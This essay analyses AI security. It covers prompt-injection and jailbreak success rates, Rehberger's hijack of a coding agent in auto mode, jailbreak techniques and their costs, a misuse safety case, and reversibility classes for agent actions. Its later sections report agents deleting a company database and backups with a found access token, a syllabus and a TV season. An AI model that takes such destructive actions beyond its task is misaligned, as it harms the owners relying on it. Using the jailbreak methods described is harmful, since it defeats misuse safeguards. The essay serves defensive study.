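Anthropic's recent system cards, the test reports that developers publish with each new model, give attackers' success rates for both one try and many. The card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, includes a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan. The test had 28 scenarios and used 1,130 attacks from a public competition, which Gray Swan selected because they had worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single try succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%.

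Models have become harder to attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of an earlier Gray Swan test in which Opus 4.5 did better than its rivals, but attackers still succeeded against it 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

But these rates can change even when the model doesn't. Gray Swan expanded its test to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks for the card of a later model, Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5's rate rose from 0.2% to 0.4% for one try and from 2.0% to 4.8% for 15 tries. The test setup also sent some requests flagged by Anthropic's classifiers to an older model, which it hadn't done before, though Anthropic found that this made the models no easier to attack. Fable 5.1 had the lowest rates, at 0.1% for one try and 1.0% for 15.

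Fable 5.1 resisted a fixed collection of attacks better than Opus 5, but it did worse than Opus 5 in a second test, against an automated attacker. Gray Swan had trained the attacker on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. The attacker then got 200 tries at each scenario. It succeeded in 9.26% of its tries against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, it succeeded in 2.68% of its tries, and at least once in 27 scenarios.

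Anthropic then added probes that scan incoming material for hidden instructions. The share of successful tries against Fable 5.1 fell by more than three quarters, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but the number of scenarios broken fell by less than half, from 31 to 18. Many of the successes that the probes removed were in scenarios the attacker could still break with other tries.

VentureBeat found an even wider spread within one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 tries succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single try succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers with 200 tries succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

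All these results fall well below the independent formula.

| Test | Success per try | Number of tries | If tries were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, collected attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, collected attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, first card | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | over 99.9% | 77.5% |
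| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

Attacks succeeded often in some scenarios and never in others. This helps the owner of a resistant scenario, but owners usually can't tell in advance which kind they have. An attacker with many possible targets can abandon the hard ones and try others.

OpenAI has published less about repeated tries in its system cards. According to VentureBeat, the card for GPT-5.5 gave one prompt injection score, for attacks that OpenAI already knew. The model scored 0.963, meaning that 3.7% of attacks succeeded, while the previous model had scored 0.998. The chance of at least one success in 15 tries could be anywhere from 3.7%, if repeating an attack always gives the same result, to 43%, if the tries are independent. An attacker who learns from earlier tries could do better still. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection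 Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the next card showed few failures when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools and outside content.

OpenAI also reports that, in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI backs up these refusals with additional classifiers and account checks. But the refusal rate is again a rate per request, and it doesn't measure how many of the refused requests would get through if an attacker reworded them.

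### No successes in 720 tries, then up to 80%

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action, would become the default for most Claude Code subscribers. The announcement included the test in which none of 720 attacks on auto mode succeeded. Anthropic had commissioned the test from Trajectory Labs, which kept the 72 scenarios hidden from Anthropic. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as data theft or fraud. In the same test, 5.83% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's comparable mode.

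Two details in Anthropic's account limit what we can conclude from the fact that no attacks succeeded with auto mode on. First, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and used them unchanged on the newer ones. The attacks were new to those models, but nobody adjusted them after seeing them fail. Second, even without auto mode, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. If each of the three Claude models faced all 720 attacks, that is about two successes in 2,160 tries, which left auto mode only about two attacks to stop. The test is therefore good evidence that the models resist attacks tuned on a predecessor, but very thin evidence about what auto mode's classifier adds.

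Willison responded the next day that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every step, but wanted more independent confirmation. Willison also pointed to another test in the announcement, in which the classifier missed 11% of dangerous commands.

Johann Rehberger's successful attack followed later that month. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a user asked Claude Opus 5, running in auto mode, to summarise a web page, and the agent ran Rehberger's code on the user's computer. The code opened the calculator, a customary harmless way to prove that it could have done anything else. The attack had three variants, each run five times, with success rates between 60% and 80%. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

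Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few runs, Claude detected the intrusion and tried to shut the program down, but auto mode blocked the shutdown command.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was as designed. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company described auto mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". This is consistent with the announcement, which had advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves, but it is harder to reconcile with making the mode a default, since people who never chose the setting are unlikely to have read that advice.

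The two results are consistent because Rehberger had found a different kind of attack from those in the 720 tries. For those tries, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.4% on the success rate. If that limit had applied to Rehberger's attack, the chance of three or more successes in five runs would have been less than one in a million. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and even 15% is far above 0.4%.

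Trajectory Labs had tested prompt injection. Rehberger instead arranged the agent's surroundings so that a series of harmless-looking steps ended with the agent running hostile code. The attack contained no hidden instruction for the model to obey by mistake, as a reader pointed out and Willison accepted in a correction on 30 August.

A test can easily miss such an attack. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks of this kind make up one in 1,000 of the attacks testers might think of. A random draw of 72 scenarios will then contain none of them 93% of the time. Even if these attacks work 80% of the time, they add only 0.08 percentage points to the average success rate. An attacker who knows about them will use only these and succeed 80% of the time.

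Running more tests of the same kind adds assurance only slowly. In June, Willison (2026) described 6,000 failed attempts to break an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6. If the attempts were independent, they would put the success rate of such attacks below 0.05%. Willison took them as a sign that attacks had become much harder, but still advised against relying on the model where a prompt injection could do irreversible damage.

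### Is 99% a failing grade?

*The Economist* urged AI engineers to think like the builders of Victorian England, who couldn't trust their iron and so made everything stronger than it needed to be. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, Willison agreed that software built on language models generally needs such tolerances, but not that they are enough for application security, where he considers 99% a failing grade.

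Bridge builders can estimate the heaviest traffic, add a margin and accept a few weak girders, because nobody is looking for the weak ones in order to overload them. If a saboteur is looking, the margin has to hold at the weakest girder. Spare girders also help less, because the saboteur can look for a spot where one load breaks both a girder and its spare.

Many security professionals would reply that all security is risk management. No lock stops every burglar, and banks accept some card fraud because stopping all of it would cost more than the fraud. Anthropic's announcement describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command while approving an agent's actions. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and auto mode would have caught 89% of the same commands. By Willison's standard, neither protection is sufficient, but the standard gives no basis for choosing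 between them. A company that has to choose should obviously pick auto mode.

Retrying can also be costly. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know exactly what system they are attacking, and that each further try makes detection more likely. Suppose a try succeeds with probability *p*, and each failed try gets the attacker permanently shut out with probability *q*. The chance of succeeding before being shut out is

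p / (p + q(1 − p)).

With *p* at 1% and no detection, the attacker eventually succeeds. If the defender catches one failed try in 100, the attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is about 50%. If the defender catches one in ten, it is 9%, and cutting *p* to 0.1% reduces it further to 1%. Without detection, the same cut only delays the attacker's success.

The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the defender sees the failed tries and can act on them. A bank sees every wrong guess at a card's PIN because the guesses go through its own system, and it can block the card after three. Someone planning an attack like Rehberger's can install the same coding agent, practise on their own computer for a month, and send the victim only the version that works, so the victim never sees the failures. If the victim first learns of the attack when their source code appears on the internet,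 shutting the attacker out won't get it back.

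## When is an imperfect filter enough against attackers?

A four-digit PIN is weak protection by itself because a computer could try all 10,000 possibilities in a moment. It works on a bank card because the bank blocks the card after three wrong guesses, which gives a thief a 0.03% chance of success per stolen card. The owner can also cancel the card within hours, and a daily withdrawal limit caps what a thief who guesses correctly can take in the meantime.

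An imperfect filter is enough when four conditions hold: each attempt uses some of the attacker's resources, the defender can see the attempts, the defender repairs a breach faster than the damage builds up, and one success does limited damage. Strength in one condition can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a bank that is slow to cancel cards can lower the withdrawal limit. But nothing can replace the limit on damage. If a victim can't recover from one successful attack, a quick repair protects only later victims, and the defender has to hope that no attack ever succeeds.

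Quick repair matters most when attackers share what works. Suppose a new trick has one victim on the first day, and the number of daily victims doubles every two days. A week later it has about 11 victims a day, and 30 days later about 33,000. A filter that stopped half of these attacks would halve both numbers, and fixing the weakness two days sooner would help as much.

### How little spam earns

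Spam meets the conditions well enough that filters have kept email usable for decades. In 2008, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC San Diego measured how much money spam earned. They inserted their own machines into Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, changed the links in some of the messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites, and counted the visitors.

In 26 days, the Storm botnet sent the researchers' version of an online pharmacy advertisement to about 348 million addresses. Mail servers accepted roughly 83 million of the messages, 10,522 people visited the website, and 28 tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages sent. The researchers were watching only about 1.5% of the network's messages. They estimated that the whole campaign brought in $3.5 million a year, according to the blog Postconflicted (2008), and the spammers probably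 had to share that with their suppliers.

If each sale brought in $100, the 28 sales would have earned about $8 per million messages, and a spammer who paid more than that to send a million would have lost money. A filter that stopped half of the messages still getting through would cut the earnings to $4 per million. A mail provider can therefore defeat a spammer by stopping enough messages that sending the rest loses money. The researchers thought profit margins were already thin enough to make spammers sensitive to small changes in how a campaign ran.

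Storm also sent fake electronic postcards to trick people into installing the program it used to hijack computers. About one address in 265,000 led to someone running the researchers' harmless substitute, a success rate 47 times that of the pharmacy advertisement. A real infection also did more damage than a sale of pills, because the newly hijacked computer started sending spam itself. Mail filters alone therefore gave less protection against the postcards, and the defence depended more on repairing hijacked computers. Several antivirus companies had learned to recognise the researchers' program within a few days.

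### When a sturdier model isn't worth the price

A company can also try to build a robust model, one that attackers can't easily fool. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies shouldn't, at least not yet. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

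They compare the two kinds of model with a simple formula. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. If all errors cost the same, and training costs nothing extra, the robust model is worth having only if

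z < A × p.

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, making it robust should lower its accuracy by no more than 0.95 percentage points. Below 94.05% accuracy, the robust model's additional ordinary mistakes would cause more harm than it prevented by resisting attacks.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all errors cost the same. If an error that an attacker causes costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one, the limit becomes

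z < kpA / (1 − p + kp).

With *k* at 10, the company could accept a drop in accuracy from 95% to about 86%. With *k* at 100, it could accept a drop to 47%. Raff and his co-authors acknowledge that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. A bank can often recover a loan it approved by mistake, but a fraudster may already have moved the money to a country that won't cooperate.

Their main advice is to make attacks rarer by changing the system around the model. A company can ask for a credit card at sign-up, so that each new account costs something. It can retrain the model every quarter, so that an attack stops working before the attacker recovers the cost of finding it. It can check a random sample of decisions by hand, which limits how common undetected attacks can be. In one of their cases, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to get past a Chinese tax office's face recognition,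 and took $77 million. A better face-recognition model might have helped, but the tax office could instead have registered people in person and given them a cryptographic key.

Outsiders once built a copy of one part of a commercial spam filter and used it to design messages that got past the original. The risk stayed low because the product had other checks. The antivirus program Cylance was more exposed, because anyone could install it, take it apart and find text that made malicious files look innocent. Raff and his co-authors consider robust methods one of the few workable remedies in that case, since attackers could practise without the company seeing. They also recommend robust models for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products.

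The formula treats *p* as fixed, but attackers decide how often to attack. If a fraud is profitable, its share of the inputs will grow. A company that found attacks in 1% of its inputs last quarter can't assume the rate will stay at 1%, especially if someone has started selling the method.

### A safety case that expects the filter to fail

For more serious misuse, a developer needs a better argument than a low *p*. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets one out for an imaginary company whose model could help novices (people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The company wants to show that its model adds less than a stated amount, *T*, to expected annual harm. The argument assumes that getting round the safeguards takes time and that most people give up, not that the safeguards always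 work.

The company first measures how long attackers need to get answers to harmful requests. Experts write a set of requests covering the steps someone would need help with, and a red team, people paid to attack the safeguards, tries to get them answered. For each tester, the company plots the number of requests answered against hours worked. It doesn't ban testers' accounts, because they would then use their time opening new ones. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty, based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

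The testers should be better at getting past the filter than the novices they stand in for. The company hires them for their skill, pays them well for successes and makes sure they own none of its shares. They can attempt the requests in any order, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on the black market. If the testers need a long time, novices should need longer.

The uplift model then turns hours into risk. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time people put in before they stop, and *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*. The expected damage per year is

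R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Safeguards change *p(t)* by delaying it. Someone who makes *Q* requests per day to an unprotected model gets through *r* requests in r/Q days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes a further E(r) days, the same progress takes longer:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

The model's uplift is *R* with the protected model available, minus *R* in a world without it.

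As an invented example, suppose ten novices a year make a serious attempt. With an unprotected model, three in ten keep going for three months, and each of those has a 10% chance of success. If we ignore those who stop earlier, that gives 10 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.3 successes a year. Now suppose that evading the safeguards adds six months, and that only one novice in 50 keeps going for the full nine. That gives 10 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.02 successes a year. If novices would have succeeded 0.01 times a year without any AI, the safeguards have cut the uplift from 0.29 to 0.01 successes a year. The company multiplies the remaining uplift by *D* and compares the result with *T*.

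Many more people attack a model after its release, so the company keeps the red team working for as long as the model is in use. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed *T*, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, to restrict access to the model. Clymer and his co-authors say that the one-month limit is arbitrary. To check whether it would be short enough, they simulated a release in which a universal jailbreak suddenly appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. Novices still needed months of work to do any harm, so with the example settings the risk took three months to cross the threshold, two months longer than the company would have to act.

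The same simulation shows which harms the argument can't cover. If a jailbreak would let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a month is too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They also find the argument hard to make for harms that need only a few requests, because a few lucky answers may be enough. If there are many routes to a harm, the experts' list of requests may not cover the one an attacker uses.

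Repair also has limits. The company can stop its model from answering more questions, but it can't delete the answers that people have already saved. It also has to find out that something is wrong. If a novice discovers a jailbreak and tells nobody, the company won't see it on social media or the black market. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that even well-meaning researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them.

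The model's inputs are its weakest part, because nobody has good data on how many people attempt such attacks or how long they persist. Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model may be most useful for showing a company which guess the conclusion depends on. In the example above, raising the share of people who last nine months from one in 50 to one in ten would raise the number of successes from 0.02 to 0.1 a year.

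### The same 99% for fraud and for a weapon

Whether a filter that blocks 99% of attackers is good enough depends on how much harm the other 1% can do. Suppose a payment company faces 100,000 attempted frauds a year, each worth £400. Suppose also that ten people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a weapon that could kill 100,000 people, and that anyone who gets that help has a 10% chance of carrying out the attack.

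| | Payment fraud | Mass-casualty weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers per year** | 100,000 | 10 |
| **Attackers who get past the filter (1%)** | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| **Successful attacks per year** | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| **Damage from each** | £400 | 100,000 deaths |
| **Average damage per year** | £400,000 | 1,000 deaths |
| **Average if retrying gets everyone through** | £40 million | 100,000 deaths |

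The payment company can budget £400,000 to refund the victims. If fraudsters find a trick that always works, the losses will show up in the company's accounts within days, and it can change its rules. A large company could survive or insure against even the £40 million loss in the last row.

In most decades the weapon would kill nobody, but in any given decade there would be about a 10% chance of at least one attack that killed 100,000 people at once. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, fewer than Britain tolerates on its roads, but there would be no smaller losses to learn from first. To bring the chance of an attack down to about 1% per century, the filter would have to stop 99.99% of these attackers, however often each of them retried.

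A 99% filter may still be worth having in the second case, since it prevents 99 in 100 attacks. But to call the model safe, the developer would also need something else, such as controls on the materials or a model that lacks the knowledge.

### What it costs to break four models

In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards of real models. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and internet forums. One technique presents the model with a technical manual that has a chapter missing and asks it to fill the gap. Others add a false claim of authority, put the request into code, or follow up by asking for more detail. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The testers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and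 an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

They tried these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and computer attacks. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72.

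| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.5** | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The first two costs are what the testers spent on each model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They also estimated the cost for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak in one particular field and wants to be sure it is reliable. This was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, except in biology. For models where they found no such jailbreak, the testers used the rule of three to calculate the lowest cost consistent with that result. The real cost could be far higher, or there may be no such jailbreak among the combinations.

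FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every field. The technical report contradicts this, because it lists no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. That is encouraging, although the automatic scoring was least reliable in biology. People who checked a sample of the answers found that the scoring had missed a third of the real successes there, compared with about a quarter overall.

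The gap between the models matters even to the companies that did well, because an attacker refused by one model can go to another. A careful developer's filter therefore protects the public only from attacks that a careless developer's model can't help with. Timm and colleagues add that the weaker companies could close much of the gap with defences their competitors have already publicly described and deployed.

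But the test left out adaptive attacks, which the testers noted can be especially effective against the best-defended targets. They excluded these attacks because of their cost and fixed each combination in advance. In 2025, an attack that worked through a series of filters one layer at a time succeeded in 71% of test scenarios where conventional attacks had always failed. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, acknowledged the omission on a podcast, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* summarises his view that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a British tester credits effort and investment for real progress in safeguards, but adds that the team had still jailbroken every model it tried.

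The testers also didn't check whether the answers were correct, and an attacker who can't tell good instructions from bad may gain little from a jailbreak. They assumed the attacker already had the testers' toolkit, and counted only the price of the queries. A company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests could make the search much more expensive. Without such bans, $14,000 is less reassuring than it looks, because the novice in the safety case may have up to $30,000 to spend.

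### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

A month before that test, one of the two stronger models was the subject of a dispute about how much a single bypass matters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) finds and exploits software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with classifiers meant to block dangerous uses.

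Researchers at Amazon found a way round them. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

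The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts that the government acted out of concern for national security, and there is a good case for its decision. Only the safeguards separated the public version from one that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, and someone had got past them within days. On 12 June, nobody could know how many more of the model's abilities the method would unlock. If it unlocked the rest, attackers could break into hospitals or power companies before anyone had finished investigating, and a later fix wouldn't undo the damage. Going a few weeks without the model would be a serious loss, but users would get it back. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) also casts doubt on the safeguards, calling Fable 5 the "supposed safe version".

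Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. It tested other models on the same material and found that several weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Finding such weaknesses is also routine work for the people who fix them. On this view, the suspension took a useful tool away from defenders without depriving attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere.

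Anthropic also explained why a bypass could be harmless. It had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that a dangerous request would have to look very innocent to get through. It calls these probably innocent requests a safety margin. A jailbreak may get past the classifier only for requests in this margin, and not for those the classifier is meant to stop. According to Anthropic, no reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had gone beyond the margin.

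The two sides were largely answering different questions. Anthropic asked what the Amazon researchers had obtained, and its comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that they had obtained little, even though Anthropic ran the tests itself. The government also had to ask what the next person might obtain, because a harmless result can still expose a weakness in the filter. Anthropic could reply that getting past one safeguard doesn't defeat the others. It reported that no universal jailbreak was known, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards agreed that they were extremely strong. But the researchers could only reach that judgment after testing, and the government didn't yet have it on 12 June.

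Measuring harm against what other models offer is right for a single bypass, because blocking an answer that is freely available elsewhere protects nobody. But if every company relies on this comparison, each can point to the others' models and none has a reason to improve. The baseline is low, because Grok 4.5 is on the market and jailbreaking it costs $58.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless everyday programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity.

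The repair fitted within the month that the safety case allows, but mostly because Anthropic switched the model off while working on it. It could do so because it had kept the weights on its own servers. The 99% figure also applies to only one known technique, and an adaptive attacker would move on to a variation.

### Scoring a jailbreak

Part of the trouble in June was the lack of an agreed definition of a serious jailbreak. When an AI researcher separately posted what looked like a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that it wasn't one, because coaxing the model into continuing after a refusal didn't disable the separate classifiers. The company reserves the word for bypasses that give meaningful help with high-risk activities, which is probably a narrower definition than most people would use.

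Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| **Capability gain** | The jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
| **Breadth** | The same technique works for many targets and kinds of attack |
| **Ease of weaponisation** | Someone who knows the technique can turn it into an attack with little skill or effort |
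| **Discoverability** | The technique is public or easy to find |

The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. Every security scanner now detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0.

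Assessors can raise the calculated level but never lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that would take a long time to patch, which is sensible because a known hole in a filter that is tolerable for a day may not be tolerable for a year. They can also raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, even when the technique is narrow or unreliable, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with others. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

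The scale includes, in some form, three of the conditions for relying on a filter. Capability gain and breadth concern the damage from a successful attack, ease of weaponisation and discoverability concern how difficult an attack is, and the ground for raising the score concerns repair. The scale does not consider whether the company can see the attacks. It also has no separate score for irreversible harm, which counts only because a top score for capability gain requires severe consequences.

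The scale wouldn't have settled the June dispute. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique provided no capability gain and would rate CJS-0. But an official might worry about what the technique revealed about the filter, which the scale doesn't measure. The official might also object to a company rating the severity of its own safeguards' failure. Anthropic describes the scale as an early draft and has asked for criticism.

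It also covers only computer attacks. For biology, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how strict they should become as models improve. The paper recommends that companies report how easily people can bypass their safeguards and what a model can do after someone bypasses them. It also recommends that companies publish how they reassess the safeguards after each new finding.

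## Can an AI agent's irreversible actions be undone or held back?

A novice may need months to turn a model's answers into serious harm, which gives a company time to repair its safeguards, but an AI agent can do its damage in seconds. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent was doing a routine task and deleted both with a single command.

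Railway, which hosted the database, at first indicated that it couldn't recover the data but restored everything a few days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer that gave it control of the whole account. Someone who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by software took effect at once.

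PocketOS could have recovered without help if the 48-hour delay had also applied to deletions made by software, or if it had kept a recent backup that the token couldn't delete. A token limited to the agent's task would have prevented the deletion. Railway now delays all deletions by 48 hours.

Other owners have had mixed success recovering work that an agent deleted. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted a year of William Baude's lecture notes, which Baude recovered from Dropbox. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to the production server deleted a finished season, and the show can't air.

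### Five classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are. Its categories describe actions that work as intended, so they don't cover faulty tools.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R0, no effect** | Nothing, because nothing outside changes | Reading a file | Act |
| **R1, restorable** | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
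| **R2, compensable** | A known further step, at a limited cost, to a state the owner accepts | Cancelling a booking for a fixed fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| **R3, hard to recover** | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| **R4, irreversible** | Nothing works | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never act alone |

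An AI agent's action can be undone exactly only if someone has a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible already has the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

The PocketOS deletion met only the first requirement. A copy of the data existed, but PocketOS needed Railway's staff to restore it, which makes the deletion R3 at best. The outage had also affected outsiders. Founder Jer Crane explained that rental firms run their reservations and payments on the software, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. The restored database couldn't contain any bookings those firms had taken by hand in the meantime.

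Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels, with AI assistance, for 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They put 333 tools in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they rated 115 irreversible and only 31 exactly restorable. A tool missing from the registry counts as R4 unless its maker has supplied trustworthy hints about what it does. These hints can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but there is no hint for a tool whose effects can be compensated for by a further step. For 118 of 481 comparable tools, the class based on the hints differed from the registry's label.

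The labels are far from settled. Sufi reviewed 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings, and rated 148. Only 75 of those ratings (50.7%) matched the draft labels, while 67 were stricter and six were more lenient. The sample included all 31 tools that the draft labeled exactly restorable, but Sufi gave only two tools that label.

Ratings depend heavily on whether reviewers consider who might notice a change. Suppose an agent edits a shared document and the software automatically emails everyone who follows it. Under the written rules, these emails don't count, and the rating depends only on whether someone can restore the document. A reviewer who counts the emails will rate the edit higher. The review was neither independent nor blind, so the 50.7% figure can't show which labels are right, but a company that adopts the classes will have to decide whether such notices count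 before its staff can apply the classes consistently.

### When restoring destroys something else

Restoring a saved copy can also cause a loss. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and then someone else edited a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before both edits erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits had changed the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

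They found a similar problem in Git, which many programmers use to record versions of their code. An agent saved a version, and a colleague saved another on top of it. The documented undo command steps back one version, so it removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. Checking first whether anyone had added a version prevented this. In another test, the undo command ran after an agent had saved a version while a merge was pending. It restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was in progress.

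In the database tests, a restore could look successful and still lose data. An agent created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its starting state, but it also deleted the new row. A test that only compared the database before and after would have counted this as a success. When an agent instead changed a value in an existing row, the database's own rollback command could not undo the change because it was already final. The researchers could still restore the old value from a saved copy, as long as nobody had changed that row since.

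Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on details that an agent is unlikely to check. Researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving and reopened it. The text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text typed into a rich text editor, the kind with formatting buttons, was lost in all three browsers.

These small tests used made-up data to probe particular claims, and they don't show how often recovery fails in practice. They also didn't cover two people writing at the same time. But they support Waghmare and Sufi's conclusion that having an undo command isn't a good enough reason to let an agent act alone.

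### Making amends for what can't be undone

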